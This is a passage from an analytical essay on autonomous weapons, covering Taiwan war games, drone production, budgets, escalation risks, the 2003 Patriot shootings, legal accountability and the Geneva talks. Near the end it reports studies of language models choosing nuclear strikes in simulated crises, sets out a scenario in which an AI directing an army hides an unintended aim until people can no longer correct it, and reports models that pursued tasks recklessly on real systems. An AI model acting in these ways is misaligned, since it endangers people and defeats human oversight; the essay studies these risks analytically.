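The best-known public war game on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is *The First Battle of the Next War*, which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham published at CSIS in 2023. They set it in 2026 and played it 24 times, changing assumptions such as whether Japan let American aircraft fight from its bases. China won when Taiwan fought alone. In most versions, the United States, Japan and Taiwan stopped the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

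Those results depended mainly on submarines, bombers and anti-ship missiles. The United States used up its best long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. That is a reason to build larger stockpiles, and perhaps to buy cheap drones to stretch them, but the victories didn't depend on autonomous weapons.

CNAS studied drones directly in a 2024 tabletop exercise, in which players plan and argue through their moves. CNAS (2024) said that drones would play a critical part in several missions in a war over Taiwan. *‘Hellscape’ Swarms Could Be as Cost Effective Taiwan Defense, Says Report* (USNI News, 2024) reported that CNAS advised Taiwan to build large numbers of simple drones and invest in autonomous terminal guidance. This requires less autonomy than the outer layer of the 2026 plan, where most weapons would find their own targets.

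Games like these are good for finding hidden problems in a plan, such as a missile stock that runs out in a week, and they can show which assumptions change the winner. They can't give the odds of victory, partly because the players know that nobody will die, and partly because 24 games played under the same rules repeat the same mistakes. Swarms will do well in every game if the designers assume that a swarm hits one ship in three, and poorly if they assume one in thirty.

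None of these studies applied the removal test by playing the same invasion once with autonomous weapons and once with piloted drones. Their evidence suggests that autonomy would matter most if Taiwan had to fight without the United States, whose submarines and bombers could otherwise sink part of the fleet before it came within sight of land. Without them, drones and missiles that find ships for themselves would have to sink more of the ships, and Taiwan's FPV crews would face whatever was left.

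### China's drones

China could use the same technology to attack. Its factories make most of the world's commercial drones, so it would probably win a race to build the most drones. In Keller (2024), *The Pentagon Is Planning a Drone ‘Hellscape’ to Defend Taiwan*, Pettyjohn said that China had copied America's large drones, but she worried more about the many small ones it could launch from the mainland. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater vehicles in Beijing. That December it first flew the Jiutian, a jet drone that its makers say can release a swarm of smaller ones in flight.

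*What a helicopter's flight in the Taiwan Strait says about Beijing's war plans* (Chung, 2026) reports that Chinese forces may also have been training recently to use drones and helicopters together with rocket artillery. In an invasion, drones could search for the pickup trucks and small launchers that Hellscape relies on, and decoys could make Taiwan use up its air defence missiles. Parades and test flights are weak evidence of how well any of this would work, since China has not fought a major war since 1979 and its swarms have never faced an enemy's jamming.

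Swarms would help China most before the landing, when its targets are on land and its launch sites are safe. They would help less in the last few kilometres of the crossing, because China has to get people, vehicles and fuel ashore, and drones can't carry heavy loads such as a tank battalion. Taiwan only has to sink or delay the ships carrying them. This difference in tasks would favour the defender even if both sides had equally good swarms.

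### If the landing failed

Denial is worth more to Taiwan than it has been to Ukraine. Russia could stop advancing and still keep a fifth of Ukraine, but an invasion fleet can't hold a position in the middle of a strait. If China failed to land a large force, Taiwan would still govern the whole island. Autonomous weapons would have decided the invasion if Taiwan would have fallen without them.

Autonomous weapons that defeated a Chinese invasion fleet might still not decide the war. Hutto notes that denying Russia a quick victory led to more than four years of attrition, and Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that Taiwan couldn't stop most of China's ballistic missiles. China could keep firing them, blockade the island and build another fleet.

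## From winning battles to ending a war

Winning battles with autonomous weapons may not end a war, because the enemy can keep fighting for as long as it can replace its losses and its leaders want to go on. China, for example, could replace a lost invasion fleet because its shipyards build about half of the world's merchant ships. An enemy with nuclear weapons has another way to avoid defeat.

### Factories and stocks

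Suppose two armies each use 10,000 drones a day. The first starts with a million and builds 2,000 a day, so its stock shrinks by 8,000 a day and runs out after 125 days. The second starts with only 200,000 but builds 10,000 a day, so it can continue indefinitely. If the first army's drones were twice as good and it needed only 5,000 a day, it would last about 333 days, about seven months longer, but it would still have to win before its stock ran out.

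In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, gave Reuters rough figures for the main producers. Ukraine and Russia each made about 4 million drones a year, China could probably make more than twice that many, and the US Army was buying about 50,000. Driscoll wanted to buy a million, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but his figure for Ukraine matches Zagorodnyuk's. His figure for China is an estimate of what its factories could make, not of how many weapons they make now. Ukraine's output comes to almost 11,000 drones a day, so the US Army was buying fewer drones in a year than Ukraine made in five days.

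Most of these millions are small FPV drones. Russia's long-range drones are far fewer, but it launched a record 8,000 drones and decoys in May 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. Kasapoğlu thinks North Korean workers have probably helped build them.

### Chinese parts

Ukraine's drone industry relies heavily on Chinese components and materials. Kasapoğlu lists sensors, motors, battery cells and rare-earth elements as areas China dominates, and warns that NATO would have the same weakness in a war. Rare earths go into the strong magnets inside drone motors, and China makes about 90 per cent of those magnets. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, a leading American drone maker, which then had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

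China could therefore do much to decide a drone war between two other countries by choosing which of them to supply. In a war over Taiwan, it would presumably cut off both Taiwan and the United States. Stockpiles of motors and batteries might then help Taiwan more than a better drone would.

Autonomy adds a dependence on computers, and Russia is the side more vulnerable to a shortage. It can buy Nvidia computers on resale markets, which could supply enough for a few hundred test drones. Supplying a million drones a year would be much harder, though Russia could turn to Chinese chips.

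### The $54 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than 70 billion dollars for drones and defences against them, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. About 54.6 billion of this was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that had received 225.9 million the year before. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covered "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance and training, so despite the office's name, it was not mainly for weapons that choose their own targets.

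The Pentagon asked for nearly all the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows 53.6 billion dollars requested through reconciliation and only 1 billion in the ordinary budget. By early September, the full House and committees in both chambers had backed the 1 billion. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to limit the group's funds until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required.

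The larger sum was in doubt from the start. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that senior senators doubted there would be another reconciliation bill for defence. Two days later, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was ready to trade some expensive weapons for cheap autonomous ones. In October the defence secretary was still asking for $50 billion, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", though he left open the possibility of a smaller one.

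The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would give the group an additional 3 billion dollars in the ordinary budget. If this is added to the 1 billion, the group would get about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon asked for, which is still about 18 times its 2026 budget. The same bill includes 47.2 billion dollars for munitions, mostly missiles.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that the fighting in 2026 exposed shallow munitions stocks and limited industrial capacity, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not fix them. The argument also holds for drones, because a company that expects only one year of large orders has little reason to build a factory or find a supplier of motors outside China.

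### Losing machines instead of soldiers

The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. If that pattern held, using machines to cut an army's casualties by nine-tenths would keep public support for continuing a war about 15 points higher. Later researchers, including Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver, argued that people tolerate casualties much better when they expect to win, so the gain might be small in a war that was going well.

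Governments have already treated a war with few casualties as easier to continue. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it didn't need approval to keep bombing Libya, partly because American forces faced so little danger. On the other hand, it is easier not to retaliate when only a machine is lost. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a reprisal at the last minute, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

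A standard model of bargaining, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, explains how lowering the costs of fighting could make wars more likely and longer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. The first believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, while the second puts the first state's chance at only 40 per cent. If fighting would cost each side 20, the first state would settle for territory worth 40 (60 minus its costs) and the second would give up as much as 60 (40 plus its costs) to avoid war, so they could agree on anything in between. If machines reduced the cost to 5 each, the first state would demand at least 55 and the second would offer at most 45, so no deal would satisfy both.

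Autonomous weapons could both reduce the losses from fighting and widen the governments' disagreement about who would win, since neither would know how well the other's secret, untested software worked. They would learn this by fighting, which is one way that wars end, but constant changes to the software could make what they learned out of date.

The model includes every kind of loss, though, and soldiers' lives are only one. By late July 2026 the war with Iran had killed 18 American service members and injured nearly 500, according to Michigan Public's *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* (2026). It had also cost 37.5 billion dollars and helped push petrol back above four dollars a gallon. Senate Democrats blocked a defence bill that month to demand limits on the war. Eighteen deaths are very few compared with Korea or Vietnam, so money, fuel prices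 and doubts about the war's purpose probably explain much of the opposition.

Russia, by contrast, kept attacking in the autumn of 2026 despite very heavy casualties. Replacing soldiers with machines would relieve little political pressure on a government that already withstands such losses, but it would ease the shortage of recruits. The government could then fight for as long as it had money and parts. The fear that machines will prolong wars is therefore at least as much about manpower as about public opinion.

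If destroying machines puts little pressure on the enemy, an army also has more reason to attack the people and factories behind them.

### Bombing cities and power plants

Air forces have tried to win wars this way for a century, mostly without success. Robert Pape compared the main bombing campaigns from the First World War to 1991 in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He concluded that hurting civilians almost never made a government give in, whereas bombing that left its army unable to carry out its plans sometimes did. Michael Horowitz, who later coined "precise mass", and Dan Reiter reached a similar conclusion using statistics in 2001.

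Germany is the best-documented case. Its arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944, while Allied bombers were burning its cities. The attacks on fuel plants that began in May 1944 did much more harm. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's report on Europe found that synthetic plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The shortage grounded much of the German air force, but the government still fought until Allied armies had overrun the country.

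There are exceptions. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and threatened to bomb Utrecht, though German troops had already broken into the country. In 1999 Serbia gave up control of Kosovo after 78 days of NATO bombing, during which NATO had no combat deaths. Historians still argue over how much of Serbia's decision was due to the bombing and how much to Russian pressure and the threat of a ground invasion.

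Drones deliver far less explosive than those bombers did. If all 8,000 of the drones and decoys Russia launched in May 2026 had carried a 90-kilogram warhead, the total would have been 720 tonnes. British bombers dropped more than 2,000 tonnes on Hamburg in a single night in July 1943. But drones are much more accurate. A British study in 1941 found that only a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it, whereas a drone today can hit a particular transformer. Small drones can also pursue individual people, and Ukrainians told Hudson Institute researchers that Russian pilots in Kherson train by hunting civilians.

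None of this has made Ukraine surrender, and Ukraine's strikes on refineries have not made Russia withdraw. At most, the strikes gave both sides something to offer in negotiations. In March 2025, both governments accepted an American proposal to stop attacking each other's energy supplies for 30 days. This was the nearest thing to a concession, but each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement.

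Pape's distinction fits the drone war fairly well. Ukraine's uncrewed boats helped reopen the grain ports around Odesa, though they did not frighten Russia into anything. Grain brought in 41 per cent of Ukraine's export revenue in 2021, so the boats protected income that Ukraine needed to go on fighting. Autonomous drones that could find fuel lorries and repair crews without a radio link would make attacks on supplies more effective. There is no good reason to think they would frighten a population more than piloted drones do.

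### The nuclear limit

A government with nuclear weapons may not have to accept defeat even if its army has lost the means to fight. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the country's sovereignty or territory. It lists reliable warning of a massive air attack that crosses the border as one possible ground for nuclear use, and it includes drones among the weapons involved in such an attack.

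Russia has not acted on those words. Ukraine occupied part of the Kursk region in 2024, destroyed bombers on their airfields in 2025 and sent large numbers of drones to Moscow in 2026. But none of these attacks threatened the Russian state's survival, so they show only that Russia's threshold for nuclear use is higher than that. In the autumn of 2022, according to Bob Woodward's book *War*, American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's army in Kherson collapsed. The army withdrew safely that November, so the estimate was never tested.

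Nuclear weapons don't prevent every conventional victory. In 1999 India drove Pakistani troops from the heights above Kargil, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Indian forces stayed on their own side of the line that divides Kashmir, which kept the stakes low. Autonomous weapons could decide a war of that kind, but they would be much less likely to let one nuclear power occupy another's capital.

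Taiwan falls between the two. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and losing an invasion fleet would not endanger its territory, but its leaders might still fear losing power. In 2024 Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham published a second set of Taiwan war games, 15 in all, that included nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when China's players faced a defeat that might bring down Communist Party rule. War games are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but these give some reason to doubt that a more complete victory at sea would always produce a better settlement.

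### Finding an enemy's nuclear forces

The limit would disappear if autonomous weapons could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it used them. Nuclear powers protect these forces mainly by hiding them in submarines and on lorries that move around, but large numbers of these machines might search the hiding places.

The attacker would have to find almost all of its targets. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be less than 1 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 37 per cent. These figures assume that the fate of each launcher is independent of the others. If the attacker could expose all of them together, such as by breaking into the network that reports their positions,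 its odds would be much better.

Combat has shown that drones can hit the parts of a nuclear force that stay in known places. The bombers that Ukraine destroyed in 2025 included types that can carry nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a Russian missile-warning radar at Armavir. In both cases people had chosen the sites beforehand.

The record against mobile missiles is much weaker. In 1991 the coalition flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers without a confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and Israel destroyed many Iranian launchers in 2025. But Iran could still fire large numbers of missiles during the American strikes in 2026, and a campaign against nuclear missiles fails if even a few escape.

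Submarines are even harder to find. An underwater glider, a drone that can stay at sea for months, moves at about one kilometre an hour. If it could detect a quiet submarine a kilometre away on either side, it would search 48 square kilometres a day. A thousand gliders would need three weeks to cover a million square kilometres, and the submarine would keep moving during that time. Faster drones use up their batteries sooner, and any drone has to surface or use slow sound signals to report what it finds. A big improvement in detection range would change this estimate, but there is no public evidence of one.

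A government may act on the fear of losing its deterrent long before an enemy can destroy it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. If states believe that the first to build it could dominate the rest, they have a reason to start a war to stop a rival from building it. The paper also questions whether the winner could dominate everyone. The argument applies only partly to autonomous weapons, because a swarm that hunts launchers offers a far smaller advantage. Still, a government that thought an enemy's drones were following its launchers might let local commanders fire without waiting for orders, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

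## Autonomous weapons as independent combatants

A weapon that can fire without permission could start a war by accident, as could a nervous commander who has permission to fire. Writers sometimes call such weapons independent combatants, but they use the phrase in three senses.

Soldiers usually use "independent combatant" to mean a machine that has lost contact and keeps fighting on the orders people gave it before launch. If the drone maker's account of the test near Bakhmut is accurate, the ten drones there fought this way. The main danger is that such a machine will apply its orders to a situation nobody foresaw.

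In law, a combatant is a person. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, members of a state's armed forces are combatants and have a right to take part in the fighting. An enemy who captures them must treat them as prisoners of war and can't put them on trial merely for fighting. A machine can't hold these rights or owe the duties that go with them, so the law treats it as a weapon, however independently it works.

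Other people have in mind a machine that fights for goals no human set, like the rogue combatant in some religious writing about a final war. No public evidence shows that any weapon has done this.

There is good evidence that automated weapons make deadly mistakes. There is indirect evidence that two automated forces would escalate a fight between them, and very little evidence that an automated force would attack its owners.

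### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its software can recommend a shot and wait for the crew's approval, or it can fire by itself while the crew watches.

The first shooting, on 23 March, happened as follows, according to the British board of inquiry:

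1. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq.
2. A Patriot battery near the base detected it. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew couldn't check with headquarters.
3. The software compared the Tornado's flight path with its stored description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed the aircraft as one. Engineers had made the description broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world.
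4. The battery sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because a power fault had silenced its equipment.
5. The crew thought a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

On 2 April, Patriot radars near Karbala displayed an Iraqi ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because their signals interfered with one another. After the loss of the Tornado, crews were keeping their launchers on standby so they couldn't fire until a person switched them on. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer ordered the crews to ready their launchers as a precaution. One battery was in automatic mode, so the software fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

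A person approved the first launch, and people triggered the second by accident. Human involvement didn't prevent the deaths because the operators could see little beyond what the software displayed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software.

The board also judged that Patriots had stopped eight of the nine Iraqi missiles they attacked, and probably the ninth. A weapon this effective can still kill friendly forces because it makes so many judgements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the units observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million led to a wrong attack, two million observations would lead to two wrong attacks. Thousands of drones searching for trucks would also make a huge number of judgements.

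### How two automated forces could escalate

One side's mistake can also give the other a reason to fire. On 24 March 2003, the day after the Tornado shooting, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot's warning equipment signalled a threat, and he fired a missile that hit the radar. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange went no further because both were on the same side.

Opposing autonomous weapons might keep retaliating against each other. For example, two navies might have armed drone boats patrolling the same strait, each programmed to answer an attack with 1.5 times as many weapons to deter another. If a faulty sensor made one side launch ten weapons and each reply took ten seconds, the twelfth reply would come after two minutes and involve about 1,300 weapons.

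The clash would die out if each side answered with only 0.8 times as many weapons as the other had just used. If the two sides follow different rules, the clash dies out when the product of their multipliers is below 1. For example, if one side answers with 1.5 times as many weapons and the other with 0.6 times as many, the product is 0.9 and the clash fades. But neither side knows the other's multiplier, and both may think their own rule is cautious.

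CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars". The name echoes the "flash crash" in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the US regulators' report, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The firm had set it to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Researchers still dispute how much of the crash the firm's selling caused.

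The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss within about half an hour. The recovery began after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

An exchange can halt trading and cancel trades, but nobody can pause both sides in a war or undo their attacks, so the analogy understates the danger in that respect. It also overstates the danger, because weapons run out and most drones have to fly to their targets, while trading programs react in thousandths of a second. If each reply in the strait took ten minutes instead of ten seconds, the twelfth would come after two hours, long enough for the two governments to talk. The danger is therefore greatest where forces are already close together, as warships and aircraft often are in a crisis.

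According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for combat too fast for people to control, and some Americans call it "hyperwar". No two autonomous forces are known to have escalated in this way, so researchers have used games to study the possibility.

### RAND's war game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a war game set in a future East Asia where both sides have many autonomous systems. The players representing China left many decisions to AI but still had crews on most of their ships and submarines. Those representing the United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and sent mostly machines into danger.

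An account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, describes the game move by move. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see its purpose, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese ships in port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleet and declared victory after it withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

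RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. In the foundation's account, however, misunderstanding contributed more to the escalation than speed did. China may have thought that attacking machines carried little risk, but the attack led the allies to kill a crew. RAND also found that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines take the losses, but the side that fought this way in the game lost the initiative to the side that didn't. These ideas are useful, but they come from a single game, and different players might have stopped escalating at the cargo ship.

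Burgess Laird, one of the study's contributors, also warned in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state that fears a sudden attack by machines has a reason to strike first. He added that if an enemy slows its attacks to show restraint, weapons programmed to exploit every opening may respond to the lull by advancing. Programmers could make the weapons stop whenever the enemy does, but the enemy could then use pauses to regroup.

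### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have studied how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act in the role of national leaders. These studies are relevant to software that might advise a headquarters or plan a campaign, but they have little bearing on a drone that recognises trucks.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for 14 turns. The copies chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, but peaceful actions were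 more common than escalation. Most of the models also produced rare outbreaks of violence or nuclear use. A version of GPT-4 without safety training wrote "We have it! Let's use it" to explain one nuclear attack.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) tested newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, playing against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not. Occasionally, the game replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that side that the change was an accident.

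At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
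| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but reached it twice when accidents escalated a choice that was already extreme. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

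The 95 per cent figure includes every game in which either side used a nuclear weapon even once. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, so some of that use may not have been deliberate. The models may also have acted as if they were playing a game that one side had to win.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found much less escalation than in Payne's game when models played out a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models avoided war when they could set their own aims, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson ordered the side with the extra weapons to settle the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson played each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's game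 led to less escalation.

Other tests also give lower figures. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models that could negotiate, match an opponent or escalate chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice in 76 escalation scenarios. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and these were mostly threats. When asked the same question five times, the models gave five matching answers in only 43 per cent of cases.

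Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that governments should not base plans on such games without an auditable case that they are safe to use. One of his reasons is that when one model chooses the moves and another decides what happens next, as in Rivera and colleagues' design, the second model can also cause escalation.

Together, the studies suggest that how readily a model escalates depends heavily on the aims, options and deadlines people give it. This isn't very reassuring, because a government at war would give its software aims and deadlines. A commander would also find it hard to rely on an adviser whose answer often changes when someone repeats the question.

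### If machines replaced most soldiers

People worry most about losing control of an entire army. Soldiers limit what a government can do with force because they can refuse orders. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a small group that controlled a machine army would need far fewer people to cooperate. The machines would still serve human ends, but only those of the group controlling them.

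More would have to happen before a machine force fought for its own ends. In one scenario, an army replaces most of its soldiers because machines are faster and recruits are scarce. It then has one AI system, or several copies of it, plan operations and direct the weapons. During training, that system acquired an aim its developers didn't intend, but it behaves well as long as people can correct it. When it acts on that aim, few soldiers are left to stop it.

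No army has gone through these steps, but AI systems have ignored limits in other settings. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about models that acted on real computer systems after testers had told them everything was simulated. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The incidents show that a system can continue an attack when what it observes should make it stop. They aren't evidence of machines with their own goals, because the models were still trying to do what people had asked.

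A machine force would also need supplies. The table assumes a force that uses 10,000 FPV drones a day, each with a 1.5-kilogram warhead and a 0.2-kilowatt-hour battery.

| Need | What the force would use | What it would still need people for in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2,000 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as 200 European homes | Charging batteries and fitting them to drones near the front |
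| Repair | Motors, cameras, tracks and tyres for whatever comes back | Nearly all of the work |
| Ammunition | 15 tonnes of warheads a day, and 10,000 new drones | Running the factories, moving supplies and arming drones |
| Communications | Links that share targets and orders | Maintaining networks and satellites, which people can also jam or switch off |

Such a force could not fight alone for long in 2026. Its small drones would be on the ground within an hour, and most of its ground robots would stop within days. It could do terrible damage in that time, especially to people who had no army left to defend them. To keep going, it would need robots that could do a mechanic's work, and Davis doubts AI can replace mechanics soon.

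A machine force could last much longer if people supplied it. Supporters of a coup would do so willingly, and an AI system might pay or deceive workers who didn't know what they were helping. In the near future, a few people misusing an obedient machine army is therefore a more plausible danger than a machine army that needs no human help.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

A machine can't commit a crime, so responsibility for an unlawful killing falls on people and states. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to kill civilians commits a war crime, as with any other weapon. A commander who releases such a drone over a crowded town, knowing it can't tell soldiers from civilians, makes an indiscriminate attack, which is also unlawful.

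Holding anyone responsible is harder if the commander took sensible precautions and couldn't have foreseen the deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a prosecution would then be unlikely, because international criminal law requires intent. Commanders can also be held responsible for crimes by their subordinates, but this rule doesn't apply when a machine did the killing, because no subordinate committed a crime.

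Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the deaths in Zaporizhzhia as an example, where the drone's operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". This isn't entirely new, since a gunner who shells a village doesn't choose individual victims either. If the petrol station had no military use, choosing it as a target was unlawful regardless of who or what steered the drone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's point about proof is more persuasive, because a drone without a link to its operator leaves no operator's log or video, and a court may never learn whether the commander or the software was at fault.

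States are easier to hold responsible than individuals, because they answer for what their armed forces do even if no individual is guilty. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Nobody stood trial, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

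### The Geneva conference

Governments had a chance to agree on such rules in November 2026, at a review conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), a UN News report, describes how UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards negotiating a binding agreement.

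The UN conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to one, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

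The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of this treaty too. For now, each army's own rules mostly determine what autonomous weapons are allowed to do in a large war.

### What a force is worth if its commander can't trust it

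These risks reduce the military value of autonomous weapons even if no disaster occurs. After an incident like the Patriot shootings, a careful commander would probably let autonomous drones choose targets only where there were no friendly troops. The drones could still attack supply roads far behind the front, but they would be less help to soldiers trying to break through, who need support close by and whose position changes by the hour.

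Commanders may accept some losses to their own weapons, as in the example of the tanks in the corridor. Armies kept using the Patriot after 2003 because few other systems could stop ballistic missiles. An autonomous weapon that sometimes fails could still decide a war if its commanders knew roughly how often it would fail and could plan for that.

A commander must also be able to stop the weapons. If 5,000 of them are in the field when a ceasefire begins and 1 per cent miss the order to stop, the enemy suffers 50 more attacks and may not believe that they are mistakes. Negotiators could allow for small flying drones, which run out of power within the hour, but it is much harder to allow for an underwater vehicle that waits weeks for a passing ship. CNAS warned that machine-speed combat could make wars harder to end. This would weaken even the winning side, because a government that wants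 the enemy to accept its terms must be able to promise that the attacks will stop. Piloted drones would make that promise more credible because they stop attacking when their pilots do.

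## Whether scriptural prophecies describe autonomous weapons

Some Christian writers believe that the Bible's Book of Revelation describes swarms of armed drones. Muslim scholars disagree about whether people will still have modern weapons when the final war comes. Many of the objections to finding drones in scripture come from other believers rather than sceptics.

### The locusts, the horsemen and the swords

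A Christian named John wrote Revelation, probably near the end of the first century, to describe visions he had on the Greek island of Patmos. In chapter 9 an angel blows the fifth of seven trumpets, smoke pours from a bottomless pit, and locusts come out of the smoke. They look like horses ready for battle, with gold crowns, human faces, women's hair, lions' teeth and iron breastplates. Their wings sound like chariots, and their tails sting like scorpions. They must leave plants alone and attack only people without God's seal on their foreheads. They may torment these people for five months but may not kill them. Their king is an angel whose name means "Destroyer".

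In Revelation 9, after the sixth trumpet, an army of horsemen kills a third of humanity with fire, smoke and sulphur from their horses' mouths. English Bibles give the army's size as 200 million. The Greek phrase is literally "twice ten thousand of ten thousand", and SIL, an organisation that helps Bible translators, says it may mean a huge but indefinite number.

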